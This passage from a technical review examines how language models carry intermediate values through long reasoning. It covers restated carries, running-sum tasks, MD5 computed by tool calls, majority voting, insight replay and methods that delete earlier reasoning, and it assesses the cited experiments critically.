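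Two studies compared newer and older copies of a value outside mathematical traces. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a model kept a running counter, and repeating the exact value at every step corrected a counter that had gone wrong once. In *When Context Changes* (2026), conversations mentioned an outdated preference again after the user had changed it. When the models then gave an outdated answer, they gave the repeated one at least 94.5 per cent of the time. The repetition may not have been the cause, because the repeated value was always the most recent of the outdated ones.

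Shan and colleagues' counting task is closer, because each record appears once in the passage and again in the reasoning trace. They kept the finished trace fixed and blanked out the internal vectors for the records in either the passage or the trace. Blanking the passage records left accuracy unchanged, at 97 per cent for Qwen and 70 per cent for Gemma. Blanking the trace cut accuracy to 1 per cent for Qwen and 15 per cent for Gemma. The models no longer needed the original records by the time they gave the final count. But the trace can also contain item numbers and a running total, so its importance does not come only from the copied records.

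Dalton's addition experiment comes closest in an ordinary reasoning trace. Olmo often writes a carry twice, first when a column produces it ("write 2, carry 1") and again when the next column uses it ("2 + 4 + 1 (carry)"). Dalton used a method from *Thought Anchors* (2025) that prevents all later tokens from attending to a chosen statement. Hiding only the second mention of the carry disrupted the final version of Olmo about as much as hiding a random statement. Hiding both mentions cut its accuracy from 92.9 to 53.6 per cent, while hiding two random statements cut it to 78.6 per cent.

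The model evidently didn't need the restatement while the original was visible. But the original was usually in the statement just before, so the copy barely shortened the lookup. In a separate analysis of fixed traces, hiding a statement changed the model's predictions for the next statement about 65 times as much as for statements eleven or more places later. A restated carry might matter more if the original were that far back.

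The experiment is also small. The accuracy figures are consistent with a set of 28 problems, so the gap between hiding both carry statements and hiding two random ones is seven problems. Hiding both carry statements also disrupted other digits and sometimes kept the trace from ending normally, so the missing carry may not explain the whole loss in accuracy.

Dalton did not test hiding the first mention alone. If that also did little harm, either copy would be enough and the second would be a backup. If it did as much harm as hiding both, the model would be relying on the first mention, and the restated carry would contribute little.

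## Running totals carried over hundreds of steps

A model that works from the latest copy of a value also inherits any mistake in it. In the multiplication experiment, one changed carry altered only a single digit of the product. But in a task where each of hundreds of steps starts from the previous result, one wrong value can make every later result wrong.

### A running sum

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied this with a task that needs no planning and no outside knowledge. Their prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In the simplest version, every turn gives the model one word. The model looks up its number, adds it to the running total and replies with the new total:

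| Word given | Number in the dictionary | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| alarm | 88 | 88 |
| coach | −31 | 57 |
| doubt | −64 | −7 |
| cable | −32 | −39 |

The latest total is always in the model's last reply, so it stays close in the context, while the dictionary gets further away with every turn.

Sinha and colleagues also tested the parts of the task separately. Models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up a number or add two numbers. When each turn supplied the number and the model only had to keep the total, accuracy still declined slowly, but it was well above accuracy on the full task, which required models to look up numbers and add them to the running total.

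The main experiment tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to reply without reasoning first. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But the best model, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs. With a steady accuracy of 99 per cent per turn, half of its runs would have lasted 69 turns.

Accuracy per turn also fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as right if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the decline reflects more frequent new errors, not inherited ones.

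### Errors that breed errors

The models could have been getting worse because the text was getting longer or because it contained more of their own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier replies so that a chosen share of the totals was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

When all the earlier totals are correct, any remaining decline in accuracy must come from length. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3) showed hardly any decline. But accuracy dropped in both these and the smaller models as the share of wrong totals rose. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. They suggest that it comes from training models to predict the most likely continuation of a text, since a text full of errors is likely to continue with more.

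Gemma 3 12B kept going for longer when it could see only its most recent turns, and smaller windows worked better. Older turns can be dropped because the last total contains everything the model needs from them. Asking the models to recheck their previous total at every turn helped less. Gemma 3 models did better at first, but the longer replies soon filled their context. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on gained almost nothing from rechecking and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while doing it.

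Those reasoning models did not need the help, however. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier reply was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce the right answer instead of a likely continuation. Another possible reason is that the software removes their reasoning after each turn, so they start the next one fresh. Sinha and colleagues saw no references to earlier answers in the reasoning. The models may have added up all the earlier words again, but the experiment does not show whether they did.

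Reasoning does not protect against every kind of earlier error. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put failed attempts at a problem into the context of 11 models. Performance on eight reasoning tasks fell by 10 to 20 per cent, and the effect persisted even when a model had successfully checked the attempt. A failed attempt may do more harm than a wrong total because it also suggests an approach to the problem.

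Sinha and colleagues' best-known figures come from a version in which the model gets all the words at once and gives only the final sum. They measured the longest list each model could add up with at least 80 per cent accuracy. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six words. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These models were current in September 2025 but have since been replaced, and nobody seems to have published the same test on their successors. Later work has shown that models can complete much longer calculations with suitable support.

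### An MD5 hash in 196 calls

Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, gave a model a much less forgiving calculation, MD5, which turns a text into a 128-bit fingerprint called a hash or digest. The model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, uses about 5.5 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token. Seven software tools did the arithmetic exactly, but the model had to call them in the right order and copy the right numbers into each call.

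The state is four 32-bit words, a, b, c and d, each a number of up to ten digits, such as 4023233417. Each of the 64 rounds takes three calls. The first fetches the constants for the round, the second combines b, c and d, and the third mixes the result with a, b and part of the input to produce a new word. There are also two calls at the start and two at the end, for a total of 196.

After each round, the new word becomes b, and the other words move along:

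| After round | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | B | C | D |
| 1 | D | new 1 | B | C |
| 2 | C | new 2 | new 1 | B |
| 3 | B | new 3 | new 2 | new 1 |
| 4 | new 1 | new 4 | new 3 | new 2 |

Three of the four words are therefore the same numbers as before under different names. The model has to restate each number correctly and keep track of its new name.

A single wrong bit ruins the result because every new word depends on all four old ones. Additions carry the error into neighbouring bits, rotations move it elsewhere in the word, and within a few rounds the whole state is wrong. A digest with one early mistake therefore looks nothing like the correct one, whereas a running sum that is 10 too high stays 10 too high. The model also cannot guess the digest, and Pai and Xian avoided well-known inputs whose digests it might have memorised.

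Of 105 runs through one provider, 34 produced a digest, and 21 of those were right. Pai and Xian report a success rate of 62 per cent, which excludes the 71 runs that produced no digest, some of which they had aborted during development. Counting every run, the rate is 20 per cent. Still, a 62 per cent success rate among completed runs corresponds to about one fatal error in 400 calls. At 99 per cent accuracy per call, only 14 per cent of runs would get through 196 calls without a fatal error.

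Because the tools were exact, every error came from the model. The most common error was shifting the words incorrectly, which put a correct number under the wrong name. Seven of the longer runs also jumped from round 39 to round 48, and none of them succeeded. Skipping eight rounds removes 24 calls, which would explain why some runs finished after 172 calls. Like the Code World Model, gpt-oss could lose its place in a procedure while the values it needed were still in the context.

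### What kept the calculation exact

Whether the model had its earlier reasoning in context made the largest difference. gpt-oss writes its reasoning in a separate channel from its visible messages. Some providers feed that channel back to the model on the next turn, while others drop it. Without that reasoning, the model usually began to loop or finished early within the first 12 to 24 calls.

The numbers were still in the earlier tool calls and results, so the reasoning must have contributed something else, perhaps a record of which word was which and what came next. But when Pai and Xian moved exactly the same text into the visible messages, the model failed just as early. The model probably depends on finding its notes where it learned to put them, so the experiment does not show that a model without a reasoning channel would need such notes. Pai and Xian also do not give success rates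 for the runs without the channel.

The other safeguard was voting. In the hardest version, a second copy of the model replaced the exact tools. This "worker" answered each question three times, and the majority answer counted. It typically erred by subtracting the wrong multiple of 2³² when a sum grew too large, and the vote removed nearly all of these errors. Pai and Xian report that the two copies computed whole hashes this way, but they don't report how often the copies succeeded.

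The vote guarded against arithmetic errors but not against errors in the state. If the main model had passed on a wrong word, the run still failed even when the vote corrected every answer from the worker.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) extended the vote to the state. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to GPT-4.1-mini contained the strategy, the last move and the current positions of all the disks. The model replied with the next move and the new positions, and only these carried over to the next call. This is a state-only method, like the one used for the 14,055-step program run.

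At every step, the system collected replies until one combination of move and positions was three votes ahead of any other. It threw out replies that were too long or in the wrong format, since these often came from confused reasoning. The system solved the whole puzzle without an error. A model can therefore carry a restated state through a million steps without seeing the history, provided the system checks each restatement before using it.

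### The arithmetic of copying errors

Rewriting more values gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If each value is right with probability p and the model writes m values at each of t steps, the chance that all of them are right is p^(m × t). At 99.99 per cent accuracy per value, it works out as follows:

| Steps | One value per step | Five values per step |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
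| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 10,000 | 0.37 | 0.007 |

Run length is very sensitive to p. With one value per step, half of the runs last about 6,900 steps when p is 99.99 per cent and 69,000 when it is 99.999 per cent. Current models show the same compounding on a smaller scale. In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed an average segment of a long command-line task 88 per cent of the time, and GLM-5.3-Flash 74 per cent. After six segments, 47 per cent of the Claude runs and 16 per cent of the GLM runs remained.

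The figures in the table seem to favour a changes-only trace over a full-state trace with five variables, but they don't account for any difference in how reliably the model finds a value in each format. The four extra copies add about 4 errors in 10,000 steps. Copying everything is safer if the changes-only model fails to find an old value more often than that, counting only failures that a nearby copy would have prevented. With 5 such failures in 10,000 steps, the changes-only trace would have a 0.55 probability of reaching 1,000 steps without an error, down from 0.90 and below the full-state trace's 0.61.

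Copying can also be much more accurate than 99.99 per cent. Hou and colleagues' addition model miscopied about one digit in 750,000. For a model that accurate, even a small improvement in lookups would justify the extra copies.

### How the assumptions fail

The formula treats errors as independent and equally likely at every step. Self-conditioning, in which earlier errors make new ones more likely, violates this assumption but does not change the figures in the table, because they count only flawless runs. It matters when a task tolerates a few mistakes or the model tries to recover from one. But when accuracy declines because of length alone, as it does in the smaller models even with a correct history, flawless runs are rarer than the formula predicts.

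Errors can also cluster at particular steps. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested models on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of pieces swap places along a row. With 13 pieces on each side, the puzzle takes 195 moves. Most moves were easy, but at this size o4-mini got some moves wrong more than half the time. When each call contained only the current state, o4-mini finished no runs.

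Voting made no difference, because it depends on the right answer being the most common one. For a model that is right with probability p, against a single rival answer, the chance of choosing correctly with a lead of k votes is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

If each sample is correct with probability p = 0.999 and an answer must lead by k = 3 votes to win, voting picks the wrong answer in about one step in a billion, and a million steps all succeed with probability 0.999. If p is below 0.5, requiring a larger lead makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

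Pushkin and Abbé handled the hard moves by giving the model a little more context. When its answers disagreed, it predicted eight moves ahead from both the current state and the previous one, and the next move was chosen by a vote among these overlapping predictions. o4-mini then solved 76 per cent of the puzzles. GPT-5.2 went from solving none of the puzzles with 15 pieces on each side to solving all of them. A wrong move sometimes becomes apparent only from what follows, so a model that works on one isolated state at a time can miss the error.

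The assumption of equally reliable lookups also fails when the right entry resembles many others. In *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning*, Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave models a list of 80 rules such as "From cat, on action red, go to desk." With 40 states and two rules per state, Gemini 2.5 Flash was still perfect after 50 steps. With two states and 40 rules per state, only about half of its runs were still on track at that point. The model's last reply contained the current state in both cases, so the hard part was probably finding the right rule among 40 similar ones, which restating the state could not help with.

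### Whether the model looks back

In theory, keeping the original values in view protects against copying errors, because the model can recompute a running total from them. But this only helps if the model detects the error or rechecks the total without being prompted.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* tested Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, on keeping a running count. The model received one record per message and had to state how many it had processed so far. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. But when one of its counts was raised by 10, the count was still 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later in all 20 runs. All the records were still in the context, so the model could have recounted them, but it apparently just kept adding 1 to its last answer.

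Repeated reminders of the right count corrected the model within two steps, but a single reminder was less reliable. In another test, irrelevant text before each message caused counting errors, and the model got one reminder after its first mistake. It never returned to the right count in 5 of 15 runs, and in several others it did so only temporarily. The wrong value in its own replies continued to influence its count despite the correction.

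Models are less likely to follow a wrong value on problems they can solve without it. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, changed one step in the reasoning of Gemma 2 9B and let it continue. On GSM8K, the final answer was wrong in 3.9 per cent of cases. On harder arithmetic with several operations, changing a number led to a wrong answer in 64.5 per cent of cases. A running total over hundreds of steps is closer to the harder arithmetic, because the model cannot easily work out the answer another way.

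Reasoning models sometimes recover from earlier errors. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted errors such as "3 + 4 = 6" in the models' reasoning. Qwen3-4B recovered within its reasoning in 43 per cent of GSM8K problems and 82 per cent of problems in the harder MATH500 set. Three models from the DeepSeek-R1 family rarely corrected the error openly on GSM8K, but often gave the right answer after reasoning that had ended with a wrong one.

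The models recovered much less often from their own errors than from planted ones. On GSM8K, the smallest R1 model's reasoning reached a wrong result in 17.5 per cent of cases, and the model still gave the right answer in only about one in nine of those. Planted errors are often ones the model would not have made, which probably makes them easier to spot, so experiments that use them may overstate how well models catch their own errors.

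Models may even contain the information needed to catch an error. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on models' internal vectors, and it distinguished right from wrong traces well. The models' stated confidence was nearly the same for both, at 4.87 out of 5 for right traces and 4.55 for wrong ones. All four attempts to correct the reasoning using the internal signal failed.

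Letting other software keep the state is safer. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, had three older models track budgets, stock and similar quantities over 100 turns. With the full conversation in view, accuracy fell from about 60 to 10 per cent within 20 turns. When a program supplied the correct current state instead of the history, accuracy was 52 to 59 percentage points higher. This change simultaneously shortened the context, removed the models' earlier errors and supplied the right values, so it is unclear which of these helped most.

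Most tasks do not come with a program that can supply the correct state. *FlowState* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines a short working state written by the model with a store of older records and original tool results, which the model can open when it needs them. On one set of customer-service tasks, this raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's pass rate by 14 percentage points over keeping the full history in view, with about 40 per cent fewer tokens. But the model still has to decide when to open a record, so a wrong value can stay in the working state if the model has no reason to doubt it.

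## Repeating key conclusions during long mathematical reasoning

A running total is easy to restate because one number summarizes everything before it. In competition mathematics, the answer may depend on half a dozen results scattered through a trace that can run to tens of thousands of tokens, much of it dead ends and repeated checks. *Stateful Reasoning via Insight Replay* (Lei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model does better if it lists those results again late in the trace. Its method, InsightReplay, keeps the original results in context, so it is closer to a test of restating than methods that delete the older text.

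### How much a short list of conclusions holds

Lei and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write 16 traces for each of 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The same model then picked five to seven key conclusions from each trace, each a single sentence with specific numbers or equations. The researchers put different combinations of trace, conclusions and question into the space for the model's reasoning, then measured the probability the model assigned to the correct answer immediately after this text.

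| Text in the reasoning space | Tokens | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 16,731 | 0.512 |
| Conclusions only | 236 | 0.387 |
| Full trace, then conclusions | 16,967 | 0.545 |
| Question again, then conclusions | 378 | 0.273 |
| Full trace, question again, conclusions | 17,109 | 0.557 |
| Random text, then conclusions | 16,967 | 0.127 |
| Random text, question again, conclusions | 17,109 | 0.131 |

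The conclusions alone kept three-quarters of the full trace's probability with 1.4 per cent of its tokens. Adding them to the full trace raised the probability from 0.512 to 0.545. This second comparison is the most relevant to restating, because the full trace already contained the conclusions.

However, the gain may have a trivial cause. Lei and colleagues asked for specific results and did not exclude the final answer, so many lists probably ended with it. Repeating the answer just before the model has to give it would raise that answer's probability without helping the model reason. The team also did not try putting the copies further back, or adding other sentences from the trace instead, so the result does not show whether nearness matters.

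The rows with random text suggest that placing the conclusions near the answer is not enough. The conclusions were as close to the answer in those rows as when they stood alone, yet the probability fell to a third. Softmax dilution may explain some of the drop. The model had also never seen reasoning that starts with 17,000 tokens of gibberish, which could have disrupted its predictions in other ways.

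### Repeating the question

Repeating the question raised the probability slightly when the full trace was present, from 0.545 to 0.557, but lowered it from 0.387 to 0.273 when only the conclusions were present. Lei and colleagues do not explain the drop. Perhaps a second copy of the question looks like the start of a new attempt, which would make an immediate answer less likely.

An older and broader test found that repetition usually helps. In *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Xu, Tao and colleagues (2023) wrote each question twice in the prompt, separated by an instruction to read it again. With step-by-step reasoning, this raised Llama-2-70B's score on GSM8K from 49.7 to 56.7 per cent and ChatGPT's from 78.8 to 80.6. But Llama-2-70B's score fell from 74.2 to 69.4 per cent on one set of simple addition and subtraction problems, and ChatGPT improved in only 71 per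 cent of the comparisons. Scores peaked at two or three readings and then declined.

Xu and colleagues explain the benefit by the direction of attention, without reference to distance. A token can attend only to earlier tokens, so the model encodes the opening words of a question before it reaches the part that specifies what to find. When the question is repeated, every word in the second copy can attend to the whole first copy, so the second copy's vectors can contain information that the first copy's could not.

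A restated conclusion might benefit in the same way, because the model encodes the copy after everything it has worked out since first stating the conclusion. This benefit would be separate from shortening a lookup, marking the current version or carrying the state. Neither team tested for it with intermediate results.

### Whether attention fades with distance

Lei and colleagues argue for replay on the grounds that a model's attention to a conclusion weakens as the trace grows. They measured this in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-31B, again on 60 AIME problems. After a larger model marked the key conclusions in each trace, they inserted blank filler (a newline and a space) at sentence boundaries between each conclusion and the answer. They compared attention scores before softmax, so that dilution would not affect the measurement.

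When the distance between a conclusion and the answer token increased by 40 per cent, the average attention score from the answer token to the conclusion fell by 19.2 per cent in Qwen's last layer and by 3.3 per cent in Gemma's last full-attention layer. These falls could not be assumed, because Barbero and colleagues had shown that rotary encodings need not make scores fall with distance.

But a token's weight depends on how its raw score compares with the scores of other tokens. Suppose again that the needed token scores 8 and 999 others score 0, which gives it a weight of 0.75. If its score falls by 19.2 per cent and the others stay at 0, its weight drops to 0.39. If all 1,000 scores fall by the same amount, its weight doesn't change. Lei and colleagues report only the scores of the conclusions, so their figures are consistent with either case.

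Their averages also cover every head in a layer, and the few heads that fetch conclusions may behave differently from the rest. The filler also complicates the result, because the answer token's query depends on all the text before it. Most importantly, the researchers did not check whether the padded traces produced more wrong answers, so the experiment shows that scores fell but not whether lower scores cause errors.

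They also present a theorem that replay raises the best achievable accuracy. It starts from an earlier model in which each of N steps succeeds with a probability p that depends on N. To this they add an accessibility factor Φ(i), which multiplies the chance of success at step i. They assume that Φ starts at 1, always decreases and eventually reaches zero. Without replay, the chance that all N steps succeed is proportional to

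p^N × Φ(1) × Φ(2) × … × Φ(N).

Replay keeps the conclusions at a fixed short distance d₀, so every factor becomes Φ(d₀). If d₀ is less than one step, Φ(d₀) is larger than every factor it replaces, so replay must perform better.

The result therefore follows almost directly from the assumption. Even a mild decline has a large effect in this model. If Φ falls by 0.1 per cent per step, the factors for 50 steps multiply to 0.28, whereas replay from half a step away would keep the product at 0.98. A 3.3 or 19.2 per cent decline in an attention score over a 40 per cent increase in distance is not evidence that access falls to zero. The model also assumes that replaying never introduces a mistake and that fresh copies are available at every step, which is not how the main experiments worked.

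### Replaying conclusions after the trace

In outline, InsightReplay alternates between stretches of reasoning and lists of conclusions. In the main experiments, however, the first list comes only after the model has finished its reasoning:

1. The model writes a complete trace and an answer.
2. In a separate prompt, the same model lists its most important conclusions without judging them. It may list two for a trace of up to 5,000 tokens and one more for each further 5,000, up to a maximum of 11.
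3. Software reopens the trace just before its end and inserts the question, the list, the current answer and a first-person remark about verifying each conclusion.
4. The model continues reasoning from there and answers again.

Lei and colleagues illustrate this with a problem that asks for the probability that a random subset of the 15 divisors of 2025 has 2025 as its least common multiple. A small Gemma 4 model correctly reduced the count of suitable subsets to 256 × (128 − 16 − 4 + 1), but calculated the bracket as 105 instead of 109 and gave the answer 233. It repeated the mistake in its list of conclusions. When it then went through the list, it recalculated the bracket and reached the correct answer, 237.

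The copy helped here by giving the model something specific to check, not by preserving a result, since the result was wrong. Fading attention is an unlikely cause of the original error, because the whole trace was 3,326 tokens long and the error came in the last simplification.

### How much of the gain comes from restating

The main experiment used six open models, a smaller and a larger one from each of three families (Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and the distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1). Each model attempted every problem 16 times in four benchmarks: two mathematics competitions (AIME and the harder HMMT), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and 62 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. As a control, Lei and colleagues told the models to double-check their work after the first trace but did not replay any conclusions.

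| Method | Average accuracy | Gain in points | Average tokens | Tokens relative to standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reasoning | 62.1% | – | 16,891 | 1.00 |
| Control: keep thinking | 62.7% | +0.61 | 18,987 | 1.12 |
| One replay round | 63.0% | +0.90 | 19,255 | 1.14 |
| Three replay rounds | 63.8% | +1.65 | 23,032 | 1.36 |

Three rounds of replay improved accuracy in all 24 combinations of model and benchmark. Lei and colleagues report a gain of 1.65 points, compared with 0.61 for the control, and attribute the difference, more than 60 per cent of the gain, to replay. But three rounds added almost three times as many tokens as the control did. One round is the fairer comparison because it used nearly the same number of tokens as the control, and it beat the control by only 0.29 points.

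The experiment had no control with three rounds of further thinking. Per 1,000 extra tokens, the control gained 0.29 points, one replay round 0.38 and three replay rounds 0.27. Further thinking usually brings diminishing returns, so a longer control might well have fallen behind three rounds of replay, but the experiment cannot show by how much.

Even the 0.29 points may not come from restating results. The inserted text also repeats the question, states the current answer and tells the model to verify each conclusion in turn, while the control prompt is a general instruction to double-check. The divisor problem shows how much the instruction to verify each conclusion can matter.

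The average also depends a good deal on the larger R1 model's rise from 25.8 to 35.0 per cent on the programming problems. Without this case, the average gain from three rounds is about 1.3 points. In some other cases the control did better than replay. On HMMT, for example, the small Gemma model gained 1.3 points from further thinking and 0.2 from three rounds of replay.

If replay works by shortening lookups, it should help most on long traces. Two of the larger models allow a rough comparison because they started at almost the same accuracy on HMMT, 88.5 per cent for Qwen3.5-35B and 88.1 for Gemma-4-31B. Qwen's traces averaged about 40,000 tokens and Gemma's about 8,500, but three rounds of replay added only 0.1 points for Qwen and 0.8 for Gemma. Gemma also gained 0.6 points from the control, so replay itself added little in either model. Gemma's sliding windows might explain some of the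 difference, since they prevent most of its layers from attending directly to most of even a short trace.

One analysis by Lei and colleagues is more favourable to replay. They grouped each model's attempts by the length of the original trace and compared each method's score in its best-performing group. For Qwen3.5-35B, averaged over the four benchmarks, three rounds of replay raised this peak score from 86.1 to 86.8 per cent. The control, which added further ordinary thinking, peaked below standard reasoning, though it again had only one round.

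### Replay during training

Lei and colleagues also built replay into reinforcement learning. They trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on the same mathematics problems, with the same random seed and a limit of 30,720 tokens per response. For one copy, software added a cue whenever the model finished, and the model had to continue within the same limit. This comparison is fairer than the main experiment in one respect, because the replay model's token limit was no higher.

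The replay run's average accuracy on AIME 2025 peaked at 28.8 per cent, slightly above the standard run's 27.9. The gap was wider when only the most common of 32 answers was scored, at 38.8 per cent against 34.1. The standard run's average accuracy fell from 27.9 per cent at step 280 to 21.6 at step 560, while the replay run's stayed between 25 and 29 from step 200 onwards.

However, the cue also included an instruction to check the answer by a completely different method, and a second solution could stabilize training whether or not the model restated anything. No training run used that instruction alone. There was also only one run of each kind, so a late collapse in the standard run could be partly due to chance. An earlier design trained a Qwen3.5-9B model on several rounds of conclusions. After 420 steps, it was ahead on average accuracy but behind when only the most common answer was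 scored.

### Deleting everything except the conclusions

For software repairs, Lei and colleagues used a version that deletes the older text. Qwen3.5-35B wrote a short finding after each stage of its work on a bug, and the accumulated findings replaced the conversation so far. It fixed the bug in 29.8 per cent of 800 attempts, compared with 23.1 per cent with ordinary step-by-step prompting. But attempts ended if they came close to 40,960 tokens, so the shorter histories may have helped simply by avoiding this limit.

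Other methods rely on deleting earlier reasoning. In *PENCIL*, the model marks the start of a subproblem, and when it has an answer, software deletes the working and keeps the answer, much as a function call in a program returns only its result. Subproblems can contain further subproblems. In *InftyThink*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained models to stop after at most 4,000 tokens, summarise their progress, and continue from only the question and the summary.

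Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, kept part of the reasoning word for word instead of summarizing it. When the model has filled its space of 8,000 tokens, software keeps the question, the first hundred tokens of the reasoning (which may contain a plan) and the last 4,000 tokens, and deletes the rest. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HybridThinker*, compressed each step of the reasoning into nine *memory tokens*, special tokens that a person cannot read as text because their content is held in internal vectors. The words of each step remain available to the model for the next three steps and are then removed.

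| Source | Carried over | Deleted | Accuracy against the full trace | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PENCIL* | Problem and answers to finished subproblems | The working behind each answer | 97% against 25% on a logic puzzle | Longest text 3,335 tokens instead of 151,192 |
| Yan and colleagues | Question and latest summary | Each segment of reasoning | 44.0% against 32.9% on AIME 2024 | One segment of up to 4,000 tokens, plus the summary |
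| Aghajohari and colleagues | Question and last 4,000 tokens | Nearly all older reasoning | Equal or better on three mathematics competitions | At most 8,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 24,000 |
| Liu and colleagues | Question, all memory tokens, text of the last three steps | Text of older steps | 68.8% for both, averaged over four benchmarks | Peak of 1,264 tokens instead of 3,299 |

Like the state-only program traces, these results show that a restated or compressed state can be sufficient. They do not show that restating helps while the original remains in view, because each experiment compares a model that has the original reasoning with one that has only a shorter version. Testing what a copy adds would require a model that has both. Lei and colleagues' probability test includes all three conditions. The copies alone did worse than the originals alone (0.387 against 0.512), and the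 two together did best (0.545).

Deletion can also raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to the quality of the copy. The puzzle in *PENCIL* is a 5×5 version of Einstein's puzzle, in which clues about five houses reveal who owns the fish. The comparison model's traces ran to as many as 151,192 tokens, but its context window held only 2,048, and whatever did not fit was lost. On 3×3 puzzles, which need much less working, both models scored 99 per cent.

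Yan and colleagues limited the full-trace model to 16,000 tokens, while the summarising model could write ten segments of 4,000. The smallest full-trace model, with 1.5 billion parameters, ran out of tokens on 32 per cent of its AIME attempts. Doubling the limit to 32,000 reduced this to 6 per cent but raised the model's accuracy only from 16.0 to 18.8 per cent, well below the 26.0 per cent it reached with summaries. Yan and colleagues say another likely cause of the gap is that many base models are trained on texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and reason worse beyond that length. Larger models gained less from summaries, and on MATH500 the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models scored 0.8 and 0.5 points lower with them.

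Aghajohari and colleagues made a more even comparison. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, once with deletion and once without, allowing 24,000 tokens of thinking each time. When they let the trained models think longer, the one with deletion kept improving up to 128,000 tokens, while the other levelled off. Training with an average of 96,000 tokens of thinking would take an estimated 7 months on one Nvidia H100 chip with deletion, compared with 27 months without it.

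Their design also avoids a problem in the sliding-window experiment by Muennighoff and colleagues, where the vectors of the remaining tokens could retain information from deleted text. After each deletion, the model re-encodes the remaining text from scratch, so only the text of the question, the opening hundred tokens and the last 4,000 tokens can carry information forward.

Some models can work this way without special training. With a context of 16,000 tokens, gpt-oss-120b solved 161 of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions with deletion and 159 with its full trace. Aghajohari and colleagues suggest that models learn from human reasoning to carry necessary results forward in words. If so, ordinary restating makes deletion possible. But they did not count or remove the restatements in those last tokens, so the idea remains a guess.

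### How large the carried state must be

Crossword puzzles are a hard case for deletion because the model needs the words it has already filled in. On 7×7 grids, gpt-oss-120b and a Qwen3 model did about as well with deletion as without. On 14×14 grids they did worse, since the partly filled grid can be longer than the text that deletion leaves. With a context of 2,000 tokens instead of 8,000, the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model also started far lower and stayed behind throughout training, although it improved.

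A model needs to learn how to continue from a summary, even a good one. Yan and colleagues tested their method on a 1.5-billion-parameter R1 model that had not been trained for it. The model's score on GPQA Diamond fell from 34.7 to 26.8 per cent when it wrote its own summaries, and to 31.9 per cent when a 70-billion-parameter model wrote them. Accuracy on MATH500 fell slightly in both cases, while AIME scores rose by about two points.

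A model with a large state can save tokens by not rewriting it at every step. *PENCIL* proves that a transformer can wait until the text is more than twice as long as the state before it rewrites the state and deletes the rest. For a state of 1,000 symbols and 10,000 steps of one token each, the model rewrites the state ten times and copies 10,000 tokens, instead of the 10 million it would copy by rewriting at every step. The total length then grows only in proportion to the number of steps, and the text in view only in proportion to the size of the state.

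### When the original and the compressed copy are both in view

Liu and colleagues found that a model is more accurate if it keeps the original wording of each step for a short time after compressing it. Average accuracy was 68.8 per cent with the last three steps in view, and 62.9 per cent with a comparison method that deleted each step immediately after compression. In one problem, a model trained to work without those steps calculated that a fairground ride cost $4 but later used $8, apparently because it misread its memory tokens. It concluded that a customer saved $42 instead of $6.

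Keeping the text for longer did not help further, and accuracy declined when each step stayed visible for more than the next three steps. Results also differed widely between benchmarks, which the average does not show. Compared with the full trace, the method gained 10.6 points on GPQA but lost 7.9 on BBH, a varied set of reasoning tasks.

The result most relevant to restating is that a model trained with the text of recent steps always visible relied on that text and did not learn to use the memory tokens properly. Its average accuracy was 66.9 per cent, and peak memory rose from 1,264 to 1,836 tokens. On the fairground problem, it took 37 steps instead of 13 and kept going back to the question.

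Liu and colleagues solved this by hiding the text of all but two randomly chosen steps in each training example, so the model had to rely on compressed copies of the rest, stored in memory tokens. The model made full use of these tokens only after training without the original text. Memory tokens are harder to use than words, so a model might make better use of a second copy in plain text. But a model that can continue from a restated result alone may not use the restatement when it can also read the original.

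## What is lost when repeated steps are pruned

Many researchers want to shorten reasoning traces, and repeated text is the obvious thing to remove. Their experiments often measure how much of a trace is "redundant", but the word covers the results of three different tests:

| Test | What the researchers do | What it can show about a restated value |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting | Stop a trace early and make the model answer | Whether the model can answer without anything after the cut, whether original or copy |
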